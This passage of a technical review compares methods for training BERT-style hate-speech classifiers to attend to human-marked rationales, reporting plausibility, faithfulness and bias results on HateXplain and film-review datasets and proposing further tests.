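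Mathew and colleagues trained their recurrent network and BERT with and without the human marks. They also measured bias with three scores, each based on how well the classifier ranks toxic posts above normal ones. The subgroup AUC uses only posts that mention a given group. The false-alarm AUC compares normal posts that mention the group with toxic posts that don't, so it is low if the classifier treats the group's name as toxic. The missed-abuse AUC compares toxic posts that mention the group with normal posts that don't.

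They combined the scores for ten groups with an average that stays close to the worst result. Two groups scoring 0.9 and 0.6 would get about 0.67 instead of 0.75. The explanation scores below are for attention:

| Measure | Recurrent, labels only | Recurrent, with marks | BERT, labels only | BERT, with marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.621 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.698 |
| Token F1 | 0.369 | 0.506 | 0.497 | 0.411 |
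| AUPRC | 0.643 | 0.841 | 0.778 | 0.626 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.278 | 0.281 | 0.447 | 0.424 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.001 | 0.039 | 0.057 | 0.160 |
| Subgroup AUC | 0.653 | 0.691 | 0.762 | 0.807 |
| False-alarm AUC | 0.662 | 0.636 | 0.709 | 0.745 |
| Missed-abuse AUC | 0.668 | 0.674 | 0.757 | 0.763 |

Supervision made the recurrent network's attention much more plausible but BERT's less plausible, which is odd because the training directly targeted those weights. Part of the reason may be that Mathew and colleagues chose their settings for classification, not plausibility. However, they also report that raising $\lambda$ improved plausibility, which is hard to reconcile with BERT's poor result at $\lambda = 100$.

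Attention did not become more faithful in either model. Comprehensiveness hardly changed, and sufficiency got worse.

In the recurrent network, attention's token F1 rose from 0.369 to 0.506, while that of LIME, whose scores the training didn't target, rose only from 0.386 to 0.407. This suggests that the words the classifier relied on probably changed much less than the words its attention highlighted.

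The bias results are the best argument for using human marks. All three scores improved for BERT, and Mathew and colleagues think this is because the marks often include the names of groups. They say that bias fell on every measure, but the recurrent network's false-alarm AUC, the measure most relevant to harmless posts flagged for mentioning a group, worsened from 0.662 to 0.636.

### Supervised Rational Attention

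Eilertsen and colleagues call their method Supervised Rational Attention. Its attention loss is the mean squared difference between the head's weights, rescaled to add up to 1, and the zeros and ones of the human marks:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i - r_i)^2$$

They add this loss, multiplied by $\alpha$ (their name for $\lambda$), only for offensive or hateful posts that have marked words. The loss can't reach zero if a post has two or more marked words, because the attention weights on those words can't all be 1. In the five-word example, the loss is lowest, at 0.10, when each of the two insults gets a weight of 0.5.

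This loss gives a fairly small penalty when attention picks out only one of several marked words. Putting all the weight on "clown" gives a loss of 0.20, lower than the 0.285 for the scattered early weights. If the target were 0.5 for each insult, the scattered weights would have the lower loss, at 0.065 compared with 0.10 for "clown" alone. The small penalty may help explain why, on HateXplain, 94% of the tokens the method highlighted were correct but it found only 58% of those that people had marked.

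The table shows how BERT's results on HateXplain changed with the strength of supervision:

| α | Classification F1 | Token precision | Token F1 | IoU F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.671 | 0.265 | 0.122 | 0.019 |
| 0.05 | 0.670 | 0.831 | 0.540 | 0.397 |
| 1 | 0.685 | 0.919 | 0.619 | 0.503 |
| 10 | 0.683 | 0.938 | 0.648 | 0.537 |
| 100 | 0.694 | 0.942 | 0.678 | 0.572 |

A very small $\alpha$ was enough to transform the head's attention, while classification stayed almost the same. Eilertsen and colleagues conclude that plausible explanations needn't reduce accuracy. But the classifier may hardly use this head, so training can direct its attention anywhere. The table alone isn't enough to tell which interpretation is right.

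In the main comparison, with $\alpha = 10$, token F1 was 0.651, so the highlights match human marks about as well as another annotator's would.

The claimed 2.4-fold gain over earlier work is less secure. It compares an IoU F1 of 0.539 with the 0.222 of Mathew and colleagues' supervised recurrent network, which is a different kind of model and was scored against annotators' marks that had been merged differently. Eilertsen and colleagues' own unsupervised head scored 0.019, but one arbitrary head isn't a fair baseline either. On AUPRC, which needs no cut-off, Supervised Rational Attention scored 0.753, below both that recurrent network (0.841) and Mathew and colleagues' ordinary BERT (0.778). The difference in merging affects this comparison too, but a good part of the 2.4-fold gain may come from how each study turned weights into marked words.

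In Portuguese, Eilertsen and colleagues trained BERTimbau, a BERT for Brazilian Portuguese, on HateBRXplain. They compared it with earlier results for LIME and SHAP, including some on PTT5, another Portuguese language model:

| Method | Token F1 | IoU F1 | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised attention, BERTimbau | 0.745 | 0.716 | 0.454 |
| LIME, BERTimbau | 0.670 | 0.586 | 0.909 |
| SHAP, BERTimbau | 0.683 | 0.660 | 0.846 |
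| SHAP, PTT5 | 0.736 | 0.740 | 0.616 |

Supervised attention had the highest token F1, but removing the words it highlighted changed the prediction only about half as much as removing the words LIME or SHAP picked for BERTimbau. This comparison is inexact because the classifiers were trained separately and the methods may have removed different numbers of words. Even so, the supervised highlights seem to match human rationales better than they reflect what the classifier relied on.

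Supervision also seems to have done little to improve fairness. In English, Eilertsen and colleagues report the second-best missed-abuse AUC, 0.835, compared with 0.757 for Mathew and colleagues' ordinary BERT, but most of this advantage must come from something else in their set-up, because their own BERT scored 0.817 without supervision. The subgroup AUC of their BERT was 0.717 without supervision and 0.716 with $\alpha = 100$. In Portuguese, stronger supervision may even have reduced fairness, as the subgroup AUC was 0.920 with $\alpha = 0.05$ and 0.869 with $\alpha = 20$.

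Eilertsen and colleagues give the example of a friendly post that contains a reclaimed racial slur. The classifier correctly labelled it as normal, but the supervised head put 99% of its attention on the slur. They present this as a sign that the model can handle such words in context. The model may have needed to look at the slur to judge the post. But we would expect the same highlight from a head that has simply learned to detect slurs, and it doesn't show why the post is harmless.

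### Other ways to train on rationales

Human marks can also help a classifier without making its attention more plausible. Kim, Lee and Sohn introduced masked rationale prediction in 2022. In this method, BERT sees a post with some of its human marks hidden and learns to predict them, then learns to classify hate speech. Eilertsen and colleagues list its accuracy on HateXplain as 0.704 and its missed-abuse AUC as 0.854, both higher than for their own method. However, the token F1 of its attention was 0.504, almost the same as ordinary BERT's 0.497.

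Such work now extends to other languages too, with X-MuTeST (January 2026) covering Hindi, Telugu and English.

*Human-Aligned Rationale Learning for Explainable Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports that supervising attention raised classification F1 on HateXplain from 0.82 to 0.84. It also reports fewer false alarms on posts that mention identity groups, though not for every group. The best $\lambda$ was 5 on HateXplain but only 0.05 on BullySent, the Hinglish dataset. These results are weak evidence because the paper reports agreement with human marks on BullySent but also states that BullySent has no human marks.

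### Whether the classifier changes too

Ferreira and colleagues tested whether supervising attention changes which words a classifier relies on or only changes its attention weights. If the classifier does rely more on the words that annotators marked, attribution methods not used in training should also give those words higher scores.

They trained a relative of BERT on short pieces of film reviews, with 15 runs for each setting. Some models used the joint loss. Others had to keep the attention loss below a strict limit while learning to classify:

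$$\min_\theta\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}(\theta) \le b$$

They set the limit $b$ close to the lowest value the model could reach when trained on the attention loss alone. The table shows how well each method ranked the marked words, measured by AUC, where 50 is chance. DecompX can include or leave out the classification head, the final layers that turn BERT's vector into a label.

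| Scores from | Labels only | Joint loss on top-layer attention | Strict limit on top-layer attention | Strict limit on rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 87.6 | 63.2 |
| Attention rollout | 27.9 | 27.9 | 28.2 | 89.1 |
| Gradient × input | 50.7 | 50.6 | 51.5 | 67.6 |
| ALTI | 59.0 | 64.5 | 68.3 | 87.9 |
| DecompX with the head | 58.5 | 58.4 | 57.6 | 76.9 |
| DecompX without the head | 57.5 | 57.8 | 56.8 | 81.3 |
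| Classification F1 | 94.4 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 91.1 |

Supervising the top layer's attention more than doubled that layer's AUC, but of the other methods, only ALTI's AUC changed noticeably. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the model can satisfy the attention loss in the top layer while using unmarked words in the layers below, where the loss doesn't apply.

Attention rollout combines the weights of all layers, so constraining it leaves the model fewer ways to use words outside the rationales. A strict limit on rollout moved every other explanation method towards the marked words, but classification F1 fell by about three points, and it also fell on all four sets of reviews from other sources. When Ferreira and colleagues added rollout to the joint loss instead, rollout's AUC barely changed, from 27.9 to 28.7, because they had chosen $\lambda$ for classification. These results suggest that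 F1 fell under the strict limit because the classifier needed words outside the rationales.

Supervising top-layer attention helped on some unfamiliar reviews. On one set of longer film reviews, average F1 rose from 91.0 to 93.1, mainly because fewer runs went badly. DecompX scores were nearly unchanged, so greater reliance on marked words is unlikely to be the cause.

This is strong evidence that attention can change without the classifier changing much, but it comes from one model and one task. The training marks also came from a rule applied to sentiment labels, not from people highlighting their reasons. The downside could be smaller for toxic posts, where a few insults often provide most of the evidence.

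### Random words as targets

Herrewijnen and colleagues added a random control that earlier studies had left out. For each text, they replaced the human marks with an equal number of randomly chosen tokens, avoiding the marked ones where possible. If training on human marks helps because the model learns which words matter, training on random tokens should help much less.

They used five attention losses. Attention mass adds up the weight on unmarked tokens, and order loss penalises unmarked tokens that outrank marked ones. The other three measure the distance between the attention and the target. These are the results for DeBERTa trained on all of HateXplain, with the score for human marks first and the score for random tokens second:

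| Attention loss | Classification F1 | Attention AUC | SHAP AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Attention mass | 0.73 / 0.73 | 0.80 / 0.50 | 0.75 / 0.74 |
| KL divergence | 0.72 / 0.71 | 0.82 / 0.56 | 0.68 / 0.65 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.73 / 0.73 | 0.81 / 0.51 | 0.73 / 0.72 |
| Mean squared error | 0.72 / 0.71 | 0.82 / 0.50 | 0.72 / 0.70 |
| Order loss | 0.73 / 0.74 | 0.66 / 0.50 | 0.71 / 0.69 |

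Human marks made attention much more plausible, but random tokens improved classification just as much. SHAP's agreement with the marks also rose almost equally in both cases, so the human marks explain very little of the rise. (The starting point of 0.57 for SHAP may be unreliable, since the paper gives identical SHAP scores at every training size for two quite different models. The comparison between human and random targets doesn't depend on it.)

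Herrewijnen and colleagues think that any attention target adds noise to training, which makes the data harder to memorise. To test this, they trained models on texts with shuffled labels, where memorising is the only way to do well. Ordinary BERT began to overfit after about 100 steps, but models with human or random attention targets did not.

Human marks seemed to help more when data was scarce. With only 500 HateXplain posts, DeBERTa's F1 was 0.39 without attention supervision. With human marks it reached 0.69 to 0.71 for four of the five losses, compared with 0.45 to 0.64 with random tokens. Each figure averages three runs, and some of the random-token results varied a lot between runs, so the finding needs confirming. If it holds, it would matter to a small platform that can mark only a few hundred posts.

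### Planted false cues

The clearest evidence that human marks can change a classifier comes from Herrewijnen and colleagues' film reviews, where planted exclamation and question marks gave away the label in some of the training reviews. The table shows BERT's F1 on unaltered test reviews and on reviews with the punctuation reversed, using mean squared error as the attention loss:

| Altered training reviews | Attention target | Unaltered reviews | Reversed punctuation |
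|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | None | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| 25% | Random tokens | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| 25% | Human marks | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 75% | None | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| 75% | Random tokens | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| 75% | Human marks | 0.83 | 0.01 |

With three quarters of the training reviews altered, ordinary BERT learned little except the false punctuation cue, and it did badly once that cue was gone. Guiding its attention with human rationales raised F1 from 0.55 to 0.83, while using random tokens hardly helped. With the human rationales, BERT must have learned more from the words of the reviews.

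But the model still used the punctuation, and it misclassified almost every review when the punctuation indicated the wrong label. Stronger supervision reduced this problem in further tests with half the reviews altered. The result is encouraging for work on toxicity classifiers that have learned to treat group names as insults, although human rationales may only weaken that association.

SHAP did not detect the improvement. With 75% of the reviews altered, its AUC was 0.54 without supervision and 0.55 with human marks, even though the model was clearly using different evidence. So unchanged SHAP scores don't prove that a classifier works the same way as before. The same caution applies to Ferreira and colleagues' argument, but to a lesser degree, because they used several methods, which did respond to the strict limit on rollout.

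### Tests for Supervised Rational Attention

Eilertsen and colleagues' evidence of faithfulness doesn't resolve these objections. On HateXplain, their method had a comprehensiveness of 0.417, slightly worse than the 0.447 for attention in Mathew and colleagues' ordinary BERT, and a sufficiency of −0.013, better than that model's 0.057. Eilertsen and colleagues didn't publish either score for their own model without supervision, so we can't tell what supervision changed.

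Higher faithfulness scores wouldn't show that supervised attention explains the classifier's decisions either. Removing slurs lowers the output of almost any toxicity classifier, so a separate program that marked slurs from a list could get a good comprehensiveness score despite having no connection to the classifier. A supervised attention head could be doing much the same thing. The scores can show that the highlighted words matter on average, but a moderator most needs the highlights when the classifier has made a mistake.

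Supervision could make those mistakes harder to see. In the example of the Muslim neighbour, if annotators marked only "idiot", training would move attention to that word even if the score still depended on "Muslim". The attention-mass loss is adapted from the penalty that Pruthi and colleagues used to deliberately hide a model's reliance on certain words. HateXplain's annotators often marked group names as well as insults, which would reduce this risk but not remove it.

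Researchers could quickly check whether a trained classifier relies on the supervised head by making that head weight every word equally. If the predictions stay the same, the head's highlights can't be the reason for them. To see whether supervision changed the classifier as a whole, they could delete the same human-marked words from the input to three versions of it: one trained without supervision, one supervised with human marks and one supervised with random tokens. If supervision with human marks makes the classifier rely more on those words, that version's score should fall the most.

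The most informative test would be to plant a false cue in toxicity data. Researchers could add a harmless word to most of the toxic training posts, train classifiers with and without rationale supervision, and then add the same word to harmless posts. The rise in the toxicity score would show how much each classifier relies on the cue, without depending on any attribution method. The attention weights would show whether a moderator could have noticed that reliance. If a supervised classifier flags the harmless posts but highlights other words, supervision has made its explanations more misleading.
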